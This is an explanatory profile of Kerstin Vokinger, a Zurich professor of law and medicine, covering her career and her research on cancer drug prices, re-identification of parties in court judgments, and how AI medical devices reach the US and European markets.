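# Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger: a career in medicine and law, and work on regulating medical AI

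## Who is Kerstin Vokinger, and how did a physician come to be a law professor?

Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger, born in Zurich in 1988, is a Swiss lawyer and physician who studies how states approve, price and supervise medical products. She holds a double professorship in the University of Zurich's law faculty and the Department of Health Sciences and Technology at ETH Zurich, the federal technical university in the same city. Most of her research concerns drugs, especially cancer drugs. A smaller part deals with AI medical devices, which are software or equipment that uses machine learning and that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing a health problem.

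Vokinger has held her law chair at the University of Zurich since 2022 and her ETH post since 2024. Her official CV, the University of Zurich's *Prof. Dr. iur. et Dr. med. Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger, LL.M*, gives both positions the title "Professor and Academic Chair for Regulation in Law, Medicine and Technology". The notice of her ETH appointment, the ETH Board's *22 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2024), lists her as an associate professor at both universities. In Zurich, the holder of a chair need not be a full professor. Under the Canton of Zurich's *Universitätsordnung der Universität Zürich* (1998), the university's basic regulations, both full and associate professors normally hold a chair and a permanent post.

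Vokinger's field is also sometimes given as "Regulatory Sciences", as in the University of Zurich's *Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger*, an old Digital Society Initiative profile from when she was an assistant professor. The term describes her research area and has never appeared on her CV as the name of her chair.

### Two courses of study at once

Vokinger took law and medicine side by side, and the dates overlap almost all the way through.

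| Years | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2012 | Bachelor's and master's degrees, Zurich | |
| 2008–2015 | | Bachelor's and master's degrees, Zurich |
| 2012–2016 | Doctorate (Dr. iur.), Zurich | |
| 2014 | Bar examination, canton of Zurich | |
| 2015 | | Medical board examination |
| 2015–2016 | Master of Laws (LLM), Harvard | |
| 2015–2017 | | Doctorate (Dr. med.), Basel |
| 2021 | | Habilitation, Zurich |

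Vokinger qualified in law a year before she qualified in medicine. When she passed the medical board examination in 2015, she had already passed the bar and was three years into a law doctorate on a subject that joined the two fields. Since 2010 she had also worked as a research assistant in biomedical ethics and law to Thomas Gächter, the Zurich law professor who supervised her doctorate. She was therefore working in a law faculty before she finished medical school, and did not give up medicine to move into law.

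Vokinger has two doctorates, one in law from Zurich and one in medicine from Basel, though her English CV might appear to list four. It also includes a "JD" and an "MD", the standard American degrees for lawyers and doctors, as translations of her Swiss bachelor's and master's degrees in law and medicine. Medicine appears twice because the Swiss title "Dr. med." is a further degree on top of the medical course.

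Vokinger is fully qualified in both medicine and law, but she has spent nearly all of her career in research. The clinical experience on her CV consists of hospital internships, including one at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and the CV lists no later post treating patients. She also worked in law firms, first as an intern and then as a lawyer.

The last entry in the table is unusual because Vokinger completed her habilitation in the Faculty of Medicine in 2021, two years after becoming an assistant professor of law. A habilitation is the qualification, beyond the doctorate, by which scholars in German-speaking countries traditionally show that they are fit for a professorship. The Zurich regulations allow this path because they require a proven record of research and teaching, and a habilitation is only one of the permitted ways to prove it.

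### Harvard and PORTAL

Vokinger went to Harvard Law School in 2015 for the LLM, a one-year master's degree, and stayed at Harvard as a researcher until 2018. In 2016 and 2017 she was a visiting researcher with the legal scholar Urs Gasser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which studies digital technology and its governance. From 2016 to 2018 she was also a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard Medical School, in the Program on Regulation, Therapeutics, and Law (PORTAL).

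PORTAL probably did more than any other place to shape the kind of work she does now. Aaron Kesselheim founded the programme in 2012 within the Department of Medicine at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, so its lawyers work in a hospital. He had trained in both medicine and law at the University of Pennsylvania and had a master's degree in public health from Harvard. Harvard Medical School's *Aaron Seth Kesselheim*, a profile from the host institution, describes PORTAL as among the largest independent academic centres in the country studying how prescription drugs and medical devices, patients' health, regulatory practice and the law intersect. The de Beaumont Foundation's *Aaron S. Kesselheim, MD, JD, MPH* adds that PORTAL takes no industry funding, which matters a good deal because its findings bear on whether a company's drug deserved approval, or on the drug's price.

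PORTAL's method is empirical. A researcher at a place like PORTAL is more likely to collect several years of a regulator's decisions and ask what evidence lay behind each one and what happened to patients afterwards than to start from a statute and ask what it requires, as traditional legal scholars do. In The Medicine Maker's *Aaron Kesselheim*, a short profile in a trade magazine, Kesselheim describes using empirical methods to study how drugs are developed, approved and used, with the aim of informing policy. He has also testified before Congress on drug and device regulation and sat on an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and medical devices.

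Vokinger has been an affiliated faculty member of Harvard Medical School, through PORTAL, since 2019 and a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center since 2020. The centre's profile, *Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger*, lists both affiliations as current. She holds them alongside her Zurich posts, and her main employment has been in Switzerland since 2019.

### The Zurich posts and the Latsis Prize

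The University of Zurich's law faculty appointed Vokinger assistant professor of public law and digitalisation in 2019. Public law governs what the state may do and how, including the approval of drugs and devices. In 2021 she won an Eccellenza Grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public funder of research. She took up her present chair in 2022.

That year Vokinger also won the Swiss Science Prize Latsis, an annual award of 100,000 Swiss francs for a researcher aged 40 or under. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) chooses the winner on behalf of the Latsis Foundation. Its announcement, *Uniquely interdisciplinary* (2022), gives two reasons for the choice. Vokinger combines traditional legal and medical analysis with data evaluation and expertise in machine learning, an approach the SNSF called "currently unique in Switzerland". Her topics are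 also useful to public authorities, international organisations, industry and lawmakers. The SNSF listed the pricing of cancer medicines, personalised medicine and the regulation of new technologies. Prize announcements tend to be generous, and the SNSF had already funded her work. Still, the order of the topics suggests an emphasis on drug pricing, and the caption under her photograph mentions only the fairness of cancer drug prices. The 2022 award was for work in the humanities and social sciences.

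The ETH Board, which appoints professors at the two federal institutes of technology, had a more practical interest. In its September 2024 notice, the board credited her with publishing empirical work in medicine and regulatory science as well as in law, and said it expected the double professorship to strengthen the partnership between ETH Zurich and the university's law faculty. It also expected her knowledge of regulation to benefit the teaching of medicine at ETH and to help medical software and hardware developed there to succeed, which is a rather different job from studying regulators at a distance. The post began on 1 October 2024.

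Her appointments outside the universities, like her research, have had more to do with drugs than with AI. According to the chair's home page, the University of Zurich's *Prof. Dr. iur. et Dr. med. Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger, LL.M*, she joined the senate of the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences and the Cancer Medicines Committee of the European Society for Medical Oncology in June 2023. In 2024 she advised on revising the World Health Organization's procedures for updating its list of essential medicines, and she testified before the German parliament on drug prices. Through 2024 and 2025 she took part in a round table on containing costs, convened by the Swiss federal councillor Elisabeth Baume-Schneider. None of these roles has AI as its stated subject. Of the eleven publications the chair has selected for the page, seven are about drugs and three are about AI in medicine.

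### Regulatory science and the routes to market

Regulatory science, the label on the old profile, is the study of how products such as drugs and devices are assessed, approved and supervised. It uses legal methods to establish what a regulator must ask of a manufacturer, and empirical methods to examine what regulators have allowed onto the market, on what evidence and how fast. Readers of such work on AI devices need to know the routes by which a device reaches patients, which differ sharply between the United States and Europe. Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021), in *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA*, describe both systems as they stood in the years up to 2020.

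In the United States, the European Union and Switzerland, software is regulated as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a health problem. None of them had a special route to market for AI, so a program trained on a million scans went through the same routes as a thermometer or a hip implant.

In the United States a single agency, the FDA, is in charge of all the doors. It sorts devices by risk into class I (lowest), class II and class III (highest), and there are three main routes:

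- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the US statute, works by comparison. The applicant has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate device. The application can include laboratory tests and data on clinical performance, but the comparison is the heart of it.
- **De novo review** is for a new type of device, of low or moderate risk, that has no predicate. Here the applicant must show that the FDA's controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Some of these controls apply to devices in general. Others are special controls, which the agency sets for one type of device.
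- **Premarket approval** is the strictest route and is meant for high-risk devices in class III. The manufacturer must supply valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, from clinical studies as well as non-clinical ones.

The FDA uses "approval" only for the third of these routes, and "clearance" for a 510(k). Muehlematter and colleagues use "approval" for every route, for simplicity, as does much writing on the subject. This can mislead, because a device "approved" in this loose sense may never have gone through a clinical trial. Most AI devices have come to market by 510(k).

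Europe has no counterpart to the FDA for devices. It also sorts them by risk, into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, but the class determines who checks them. For class I, the lowest, the manufacturer was responsible for making sure the product met the rules and needed no outside approval. For class IIa and above, the manufacturer had to go to a notified body, an accredited and usually private organisation that assesses whether a device meets the requirements. If it does, the device gets the CE mark (for *Conformité Européenne*) and may go on sale. Diagnostic tests on samples such as blood have their own rules but followed the same approach.

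A device marked in one country could be sold throughout the EU, Turkey and the four members of the European Free Trade Association (Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), because these countries had agreed to recognise each other's assessments. The manufacturer could choose a notified body in any of them. The general requirements were safety, performance and reliability, and as a rule only high-risk devices had to go through clinical studies. What notified bodies asked for in practice could vary, so a company could, at least in principle, look for the least demanding one.

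The two systems also differ in what an outsider can see. The FDA publishes its approval documents and keeps a searchable database of devices. In Europe, Muehlematter and colleagues found no comprehensive public register, and what manufacturers submit to notified bodies is confidential. (The rules they describe rested on an EU directive of 1993. A stricter regulation replaced it in May 2021, a few months after the article came out, and kept the risk classes, the notified bodies and the CE mark.)

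The FDA gives as one example of an AI device a smart electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity and estimates the probability of a heart attack. Suppose a small company had such a product ready in 2020. It is a medical device on both continents because its estimate is meant to help with a diagnosis.

In the United States, the company would first look for a predicate, an older program already on the market that reads electrocardiograms for the same purpose. If there is one, the company can file a 510(k), in which it compares the two products and gives test results to show that the new one is as safe and works as well. If the older products only record the heart's rhythm and don't estimate the chance of an attack, the comparison may fail. The company would then turn to de novo review and argue that suitable controls make the risk acceptable. If the FDA put the product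 in the high-risk class, perhaps because a false "all clear" could send a patient home during a heart attack, the company would need premarket approval, supported by clinical studies.

In Europe the same company would first determine the product's risk class. If the device were in class I, the company could declare for itself that the device met the requirements and start selling it. In class IIa or above, it would choose a notified body, perhaps one in Germany, and submit its technical documents there. Once it had the CE mark, it could sell the device in Lyon or Zurich without a second review. A cardiologist in Boston could look up the FDA's documents on the device to see what evidence supported it, but a cardiologist in Lyon would mostly have to ask the manufacturer.

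## What does the research group study, and with whom?

Vokinger leads a research group whose members come from law, medicine, health sciences, economics, statistics and computer science. In Gull's *Improved access to medicine and innovative technologies*, an interview the University of Zurich published when Vokinger won the Latsis Prize, she says the group uses this mix to look at a question from several sides, and that she consults colleagues and outside specialists when she lacks the knowledge herself. The subjects she lists are AI, cancer treatments, gene therapies, health systems, and how easily large datasets can reveal a person's identity. For most of these, the group studies how states approve a new technology, what it costs and whether patients can get it.

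The University of Zurich's home page for the chair shows seven bodies, evidently funders and partners: the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Swiss Cancer Research Foundation, the university's Digital Society Initiative, the Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy, the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, and agencies of the United Nations. None of them makes drugs or devices, but two have an interest in lower drug prices. The Federal Office of Public Health decides what Swiss health insurers must pay for a drug, and Kaiser Permanente is an American insurer that also runs hospitals.

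### Do expensive cancer drugs work better?

The group spends more time on drug prices than on any other subject. For example, in *Prices and clinical benefit of cancer drugs in the USA and Europe*, a 2020 study in The Lancet Oncology, Vokinger and colleagues asked whether the cancer drugs that help patients most also cost the most. They compared the United States with England, Switzerland, Germany and France, where national authorities often negotiate prices directly with manufacturers.

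The researchers studied all 65 new drugs for adult cancers that the FDA had approved from 2009 to 2017 and that the European Medicines Agency had also approved by September 2019. Of these, 47 were for solid tumours and 18 for blood cancers. The researchers graded the solid-tumour drugs on two established scales, one from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) and one from its American counterpart, ASCO. Both scales rate a drug's benefit using trial results, such as how much longer patients lived and how severe their side effects were. The researchers then calculated the monthly cost of treatment in each country and tested whether it rose with benefit.

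For the median drug, a month's treatment cost 2.31 times as much in the United States as in the European countries. The ratio lay between 1.79 and 3.17 for the middle half of the drugs. The evidence for a link between price and benefit was much weaker. The table gives the p value of each test, which is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p value is below 0.05.

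| Country | ESMO scale | ASCO scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| England | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Switzerland | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Germany | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| France | 0.40 | 0.037 |

Only the result for France on the ASCO scale passes the threshold, and it probably deserves little weight. If price and benefit were unrelated, ten independent tests would produce at least one such result about 40 per cent of the time. These ten tests used the same drugs, so they were not independent and the figure is only a rough guide. The other nine results don't prove that price and benefit are unrelated, because a weak link could go unnoticed among 47 drugs. Still, a pricing system that rewarded benefit ought to produce a link strong enough to detect. *Bénéfice clinique et coût des traitements anticancéreux* (2020), a commentary in the French journal médecine/sciences, likewise describes the study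 as showing essentially no correlation in America or Europe, although European prices were far lower.

*Cancer drugs, costs and clinical benefits are not aligned* (Riboldi, 2020) reported that Vokinger and colleagues wanted authorities to prioritize price negotiations for drugs of low or uncertain benefit, which would free money for more effective treatments. In the interview with Gull, Vokinger went further and said that the financial incentive should exist only for medicines of high therapeutic benefit.

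Matching a drug's price to its benefit is hard because the benefit is not well known when the drug goes on sale. Regulators often approve cancer drugs on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. If a state paid only for proven benefit, it might underpay for a drug that later turned out to be excellent, and the maker might launch it elsewhere first. The scales used to rate benefit can also give different results, as they did for France.

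The 2020 recommendation partly answers this objection, since it proposes negotiating the price when evidence is uncertain and leaving the drug on the market. The price could then go up or down as evidence arrived. In practice, prices don't seem to follow the evidence. A follow-up in JAMA Oncology, *Analysis of Launch and Postapproval Cancer Drug Pricing* (2021), compared launch prices and later price changes in the United States, England, Germany and Switzerland. Launch prices were much higher in the United States, and prices frequently rose faster than inflation afterwards. According to a summary of the study for the English health service, the price changes were not associated with clinical benefit in any country.

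Vokinger's group also studies secret drug discounts. According to a University of Zurich press release on idw, a German science news service, a country that negotiates a confidential rebate has two prices for the same drug, an official one and a lower one that it actually pays. Authorities and manufacturers argue that secrecy brings innovative drugs to patients sooner and may save money. The group tested this argument on 51 drugs with rebates and found that such drugs often had no high clinical benefit. If so, patients could have waited for many of the drugs that secrecy brings them sooner. Secrecy also complicates the group's own research, because comparisons between countries often have to rely on the official price.

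More recent work also covers earlier and later stages of a drug's development and use. One paper in the University of Zurich's selection of her publications compares, for 2012 to 2023, the patients in drug trials with those for whom regulators then approved the drugs. Another measures how long patients in five countries waited between a drug's approval and its reimbursement. A 2025 article in the New England Journal of Medicine discusses the growth of drug development in China and its implications for patients' access to new drugs in the United States and worldwide.

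### From drug prices to advisory posts

Her advisory posts deal with the same subject. The World Health Organization's Model List of Essential Medicines names the drugs the WHO thinks every health system should have, and many countries use it to decide what to buy. Before advising the WHO on updating the list, Vokinger published proposals for reforming it in 2022, under the title "Essential but Unaffordable", and analysed who applies to have medicines added and who decides. The University of Zurich announced the consultation report on the revision in April 2024.

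Similarly, before she joined ESMO's Cancer Medicines Committee, she had used ESMO's benefit scale as one of two for grading drugs in the 2020 study. These posts, like her place in the senate of the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, help her bring her research into practice, but they also mean she now advises some of the institutions whose tools and decisions she studies.

### Putting the names back into court judgments

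The group's work on data protection also started from drug prices. A manufacturer that disagrees with a price set by the Federal Office of Public Health can go to court, and the case may reach the Federal Supreme Court. The court publishes its judgments online so that the public can see how it decides, but it usually removes the parties' names first. In 2019, Vokinger and Urs Jakob Mühlematter, a Zurich radiologist, tested whether removing the names keeps the parties anonymous. According to *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz* (Kettiger, 2022), a conference talk on how Swiss courts anonymise their judgments, they asked which companies had fought the office's orders before the Supreme Court between 2000 and 2018, and over which drugs.

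Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* describes the procedure, which had three steps:

1. A program downloaded every Supreme Court decision available online from 2000 to 2018, 122,218 in all. This is called web scraping.
2. The researchers added decisions from the Federal Administrative Court and from the Federal Office of Public Health to the same database.
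3. An algorithm, together with searches by hand, looked for details that turned up in more than one place.

The third step is the "linkage" in the study's title. Suppose a judgment omits the names of a company and its drug but gives the date on which the office cut the drug's price. If a public document from the office shows which drug had its price cut that day, a reader can identify the drug by combining the two documents, and then easily find the company that sells it.

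The researchers identified the parties in 84 per cent of the cases in less than an hour. Kettiger ties this figure to the drug cases, which can only be a small part of the 122,218 in the database, though Swissinfo could give the impression that it covers them all. The study also identified companies and medicines. Identifying a private person in a divorce or a criminal trial would require other sources, because public registers of drug prices won't help.

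The University of Bern's *Web Scraping for a Database of Court Decision Related Documents*, a student project that builds on the 2019 study, proposes to collect other sources (newspapers, social media, business registers and land registers) and find out which of them contain facts that also appear in Swiss judgments. Vokinger claimed only that anonymity "is no longer guaranteed in certain areas". Adrian Lobsiger, the federal data protection commissioner, took the 2019 study's result as support for his view that the law may have to treat mere facts as personal data. That would be awkward for courts, because removing the facts from a judgment would protect everyone in it but prevent readers from learning how the court reasons. Vokinger therefore spoke of a balance between openness and the rights of the individual.

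Vokinger and Mühlematter (2020), in *Empirische Analyse der bundesverwaltungs- und bundesgerichtlichen Urteile zur Umsetzung des Öffentlichkeitsgesetzes*, used the same technique for a more ordinary piece of legal research. They wanted to find every federal judgment on Switzerland's freedom of information act, which gives anyone the right to see official documents. On 4 January 2020 they downloaded 63,540 judgments of the Federal Administrative Court and 129,616 of the Supreme Court. They searched the texts with regular expressions, which are formulas that match patterns of words, and wrote a set for each of the national languages. The search produced 226 judgments, and the researchers had to read them all to find the 84 that were relevant.

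Journalists were the most frequent private parties in these disputes. The courts removed the names of private individuals in only 60 per cent of cases. In 2016 the Federal Administrative Court named the drug company Mundipharma in a dispute that the company then took to the Supreme Court. When a lower court publishes a party's name, readers can identify that party even if the higher court removes the name from its own ruling.

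Researchers want to use hospital patients' records, but patients don't want strangers to recognise them. Vokinger studied this problem with Daniel Stekhoven of ETH Zurich's NEXUS unit for personalised health and Michael Krauthammer, professor of medical informatics at the University of Zurich. They examined how American, European and Swiss rules distinguish between levels of anonymity in health data, and whether those levels still fit what computers can do, according to the University of Zurich's *The Krauthammer group publishes a data anonymization reference classification*.

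American and European rules on anonymisation differ considerably. Under one American test, a hospital may treat a record as anonymous once it has removed 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers, provided it doesn't know that what remains could identify the patient. Under European law, data are still personal if anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, so a dataset's status can change as computers improve. The same dataset might therefore count as anonymous under the American test but as personal data in Europe. Vokinger, Stekhoven and Krauthammer proposed a common scale of anonymisation levels that combines legal and technical criteria, which a hospital lawyer and a programmer could both use to describe a dataset. The scale doesn't make any dataset safer, and it needs revision whenever it becomes easier to link datasets.

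### Who brings what

Vokinger's collaborations often cross disciplines, as when a physician co-writes studies of court judgments. Mühlematter, who usually publishes in English as Muehlematter, also worked on the studies of AI devices, as did Christian Bluethgen, another Zurich radiologist. Many AI devices analyze medical images, and radiologists would use them. Paola Daniore helped gather and compare the data on devices approved in the United States and Europe. By June 2025 she was at the Centre for Digital Trust in Lausanne (Zavattaro, Daniore and colleagues, 2025, *The sociopolitical discourse on health data sharing in Switzerland*).

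The policy expertise comes largely from Harvard. Aaron Kesselheim, the founder of PORTAL, and Thomas Hwang, a physician who has done research there, brought experience in drug and device regulation. Both worked on the 2020 cancer drug study and on an early proposal for regulating medical AI. Urs Gasser, who specializes in the law of digital technology, joined Vokinger in comparing American and European plans for AI in medicine. Stefan Feuerriegel contributes the machine learning expertise needed to write about devices that keep learning after approval, a subject he has covered with Vokinger and Kesselheim.

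### A project on AI governance, and a planned lab

Feuerriegel was also a partner in the group's main project on AI outside medicine, which dealt with rules for AI in companies and other organisations. The project ran from January 2021 to September 2023 under National Research Programme 77, a Swiss funding programme on digital transformation. The University of St. Gallen's *Governance and legal framework for managing artificial intelligence (AI)* lists Klaus Möller, a professor there, as principal. The other partners were Vokinger and Gerhard Schwabe.

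The project started from the worry that AI, which learns from past data, can repeat the discrimination in those data. It had four planned parts, according to the Swiss AI Research Overview Platform. The first would analyse existing law and work out what regulation should protect, such as fairness and transparency. The second would develop and test a framework for managing AI inside an organisation, and the third would study what makes people trust it. The last would turn these findings into design principles, so that engineers could build in fairness and accountability from the start. Besides finding out how much regulation AI needs, the project had the somewhat different aim of promoting its use in Switzerland and strengthening "AI made in Switzerland".

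Neither description lists any published results. The St. Gallen entry still marks the project as ongoing, but nobody may have updated it. Vokinger did publish on the legal question in those years. A colleague's publication list, the University of Zurich's *Publikationsliste* (2026), includes a June 2021 article she wrote with Nadja Braun Binder, Thomas Burri and other lawyers on where Swiss law needed to change to deal with AI. Möller, Feuerriegel and Schwabe were not co-authors, and the article may well be unrelated to the project.

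Vokinger's chair now plans a Lab for Technology, Markets, and Regulation. The University of Zurich's page for the lab calls it an "Interdisciplinary and International Consortium" but lists no members, projects or starting date. In March 2026 the page still described the lab's own website as "coming soon" and gave no indication that the lab had begun work.

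## What did the studies of approved AI devices find?

Vokinger's main empirical findings on medical AI come from two papers in The Lancet Digital Health. In 2021, Muehlematter and colleagues, including Vokinger, counted the AI devices that had come onto the market in the United States and Europe. In 2023, Muehlematter, Vokinger and Christian Bluethgen traced the older products that American applicants had compared their own devices to.

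Counting sounds easy, but in 2020 no regulator published a list of AI devices, so the researchers had to find them one by one.

### Finding the devices

The American half of the work was easier. The researchers read all 147 de novo decisions and 198 premarket approvals in the FDA's records for January 2015 to March 2020. The same records held 15,908 clearances under 510(k), too many to read, so the researchers searched them for terms such as "algorithm" and "neural network", using the kind of pattern search Vokinger had used on court judgments, and then went through the hits by hand.

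A search like that finds a device only if its documents contain the search terms. The FDA's document on SnoreSounds describes it only as software that helps to evaluate snoring, so the search missed it. The researchers learned from a news archive that the product used neural networks.

Because there was no comprehensive European register to search, the researchers searched national ones in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, each in its own language. They then searched Factiva, a commercial archive of news articles, as well as manufacturers' websites and similar sources. If a company described its product only as "intelligent" or "automated", they wrote to ask what that meant, and left the product out if they could not establish that it used machine learning.

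Muehlematter and colleagues found 202 of the 222 American devices in device databases, but only 150 of the 240 European ones. They found the other 90 through news articles and websites. The European total is therefore probably too low, as they acknowledge, and it may over-represent companies that publicise their products.

### What had reached the market

| Year | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
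| 2015 | 9 | 13 |
| 2016 | 13 | 27 |
| 2017 | 32 | 26 |
| 2018 | 67 | 55 |
| 2019 | 77 | 100 |
| 2020 (January to March) | 24 | 19 |
| Total | 222 | 240 |

Of the 338 different devices, 124 were on both markets, 98 only on the American and 116 only on the European. Small companies made about four in five of the devices in each region. Large companies were more likely to enter both markets. They made 31 per cent of the devices sold in both, but less than a tenth of those sold in only one.

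Radiology accounted for 129 of the American devices (58 per cent) and 126 of the European ones (53 per cent). Muehlematter and colleagues suggest that its share is large partly because hospitals produce scans faster than they can train people to read them, and because falling payments for imaging push hospitals to get through more scans with the same staff. They also suggest that routine care helps by producing large collections of images that companies can use to train models.

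Very few of the devices had gone through the strictest review. In the United States, 204 of the 222 came through 510(k), 15 through de novo review and three through premarket approval. In Europe, 85 devices, more than a third of the total, were in class I and so were on sale on the manufacturer's own declaration. Another 95 were in class IIa, 28 in class IIb and two in class III. A further 11 were diagnostic tests on samples, and the researchers could not establish the class of the other 19.

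Similar products sometimes went through different review pathways, even with the same regulator. Two of the three devices with premarket approval helped radiologists detect breast cancer or other breast abnormalities, but MammoScreen, a French program that also helps detect breast cancer, received 510(k) clearance.

None of these numbers measures how much hospitals use AI. Hospitals might not use a device that the FDA has cleared, and some run programs they wrote themselves, which don't have to appear in any register.

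### Why was Europe often first?

Of the 124 devices on both markets, 80 got the CE mark before FDA authorisation, and 44 got FDA authorisation first. For the 116 that used the 510(k) route in the United States, the CE mark came a median of 137 days earlier. When Muehlematter and colleagues adjusted for the manufacturer's country and size, the intended user, the medical specialty and the US regulatory route, the European lead over 510(k) clearance rose to 166 days.

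They say one possible reason is that European review was less rigorous. As evidence, they cite an FDA report on 12 devices that were approved only in Europe and later turned out to be unsafe or ineffective. They also write that firm conclusions will require further analysis. That caution seems right, because the FDA picked the 12 cases itself, and a list of one system's failures can't be used to calculate a failure rate for either system.

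Approval dates measure speed, and a quick review can still be careful. But a company could start selling a class I device in Europe once it had completed its own paperwork, while its American application was still under review. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the median 510(k) review of an AI device authorised in 2024 took 151 days. If reviews took about as long in the earlier period, a company that filed in both places on the same day could have had a European lead about as long as the one Muehlematter and colleagues found.

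Companies also choose where to apply first. A start-up may delay its American application until it has more data, more money or an American customer. Because the study adjusts for the manufacturer's country, a preference for the home market is unlikely to explain the whole lead. But the study compares approval dates, not application dates, so a company's delay looks the same as a regulator's.

The FDA approved the three devices with premarket approval a median of 18 days before they got the CE mark. This also doesn't fit the idea that stricter American review explains Europe's lead, because premarket approval is the strictest route and should then have produced the longest lead. However, three devices are too few to settle the question.

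In Europe, English manufacturers also had more class I devices than chance would predict, probably more because of the search than because of the regulators. The old EU directive required makers of class I devices to register with the authority in their home country, so a search of the British register would tend to turn up English ones. Muehlematter and colleagues suggest that differences between countries and notified bodies might explain such patterns, but notified bodies did not assess class I devices.

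The EU's Medical Device Regulation has since replaced that directive. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software stays in class I.

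Many of the 85 class I devices would therefore need review by a notified body today, and the smart electrocardiogram from the FDA's example could well fall into class III. The change is gradual, because software that was lawfully in class I under the old rules may stay on the market until the end of 2028 under certain conditions, including that its design doesn't change significantly. Still, the 137-day lead dates from a system in which much medical software needed no outside check, so it is a poor guide to the present one.

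### Equivalent to what?

Since most American devices came through 510(k), the evidence behind them depends partly on their predicates. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger mapped the predicate networks of AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2019 and 2021, recorded the software's tasks and looked for recalls. The group's project on AI governance partly funded the study.

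More than a third of the devices had a first-generation predicate that used no AI. In the most extreme cases, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001 for haematology and radiology, and from 2008 for cardiovascular devices. The AI's task also changed often along the networks, especially in radiology, and the researchers saw this as a safety concern.

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, give examples of how such a change can happen. They traced the predicates of 98 programs that help radiologists to detect, diagnose or prioritise disease in medical images. One chain runs as follows:

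1. **QuantX** helps to diagnose breast lesions. It came through de novo review.
2. **Koios DS for Breast** looks for breast lesions on ultrasound. It shares a disease and an organ with QuantX.
3. **EchoGo Pro** looks for coronary artery disease, also on ultrasound. It named Koios DS for Breast as its predicate, with which it shares a type of image.

Each product has something substantial in common with the one before it, but products further apart in the chain may have little in common. The third, EchoGo Pro, is a heart program that descends from QuantX, a program for the breast. The evidence QuantX's makers gave about breast lesions doesn't show that EchoGo Pro can recognise a diseased artery.

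Sometimes the task changes at the first step. OsteoDetect, a program for detecting bone fractures, served as the predicate for Transpara, which detects breast lesions on mammograms. The devices descended from Transpara include other breast programs and one for prostate cancer.

A 510(k) applicant has to show more than a vague likeness to an earlier device, however. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA considers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. An applicant with a heart program would have to submit tests on hearts. The predicate mainly determines which route the product takes and what standard it has to match, and the danger is that the standard was set for a device with a different purpose.

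There is a reasonable case for the 510(k) route. Of the 98 programs that Youssef and colleagues traced, 73 had no mismatch with their original predicate in diagnostic function or type of image. Almarie and colleagues found that the predicates cited by devices cleared in 2024 had been on the market for a median of only 2.2 years, and that almost two thirds used AI themselves. De novo review took a median of 372 days, more than twice as long as 510(k) review. A delay of that length could be hard on the small companies that make most of these products, and it would keep good devices from patients for longer.

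Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. In the notes to its list *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023), the FDA says that a full submission often runs to thousands of pages, most of which never appear in the public summary. A summary with little detail therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the review was superficial, but it is all a radiologist can read when deciding whether to trust the product.

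Recalls offer limited reassurance. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger found only a few that might have affected the AI itself. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, later counted 43 recalled devices among 903. Twenty-nine of the 43 combined software with hardware, so some of the faults may have been unrelated to a model. But a recall requires somebody to notice a fault. A program that misses an extra tumour in every fifty is harder to notice than a scanner that overheats, and could go on doing so for years.

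Ren and colleagues also found a recall rate of 2.6 per cent (13 recalls) for devices with a reported clinical performance study and 7.8 per cent (17 recalls) for those without one. The counts are small, and the link between reported studies and fewer recalls was uncertain once the researchers allowed for other differences between the devices.

### How many have shown that they help patients?

Authorisations have increased sharply since the 2021 count. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, found 331 in 2025, more than Muehlematter and colleagues found in over five years. The FDA's list reached 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a technology vendor. IntuitionLabs attributes 1,553 of these to 510(k), 40 to de novo review and 21 to premarket approval.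 The 510(k) share is now 96 per cent, compared with 92 per cent in the 2021 study, but the FDA's list goes back to 1995 and the two counts used different methods.

Clinical testing has not kept up with the number of AI devices authorised. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They followed links from the FDA's summaries to the American trial register and searched the medical literature. They found registered trials for 34 devices, posted results for 12 and peer-reviewed publications for 12. Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy.

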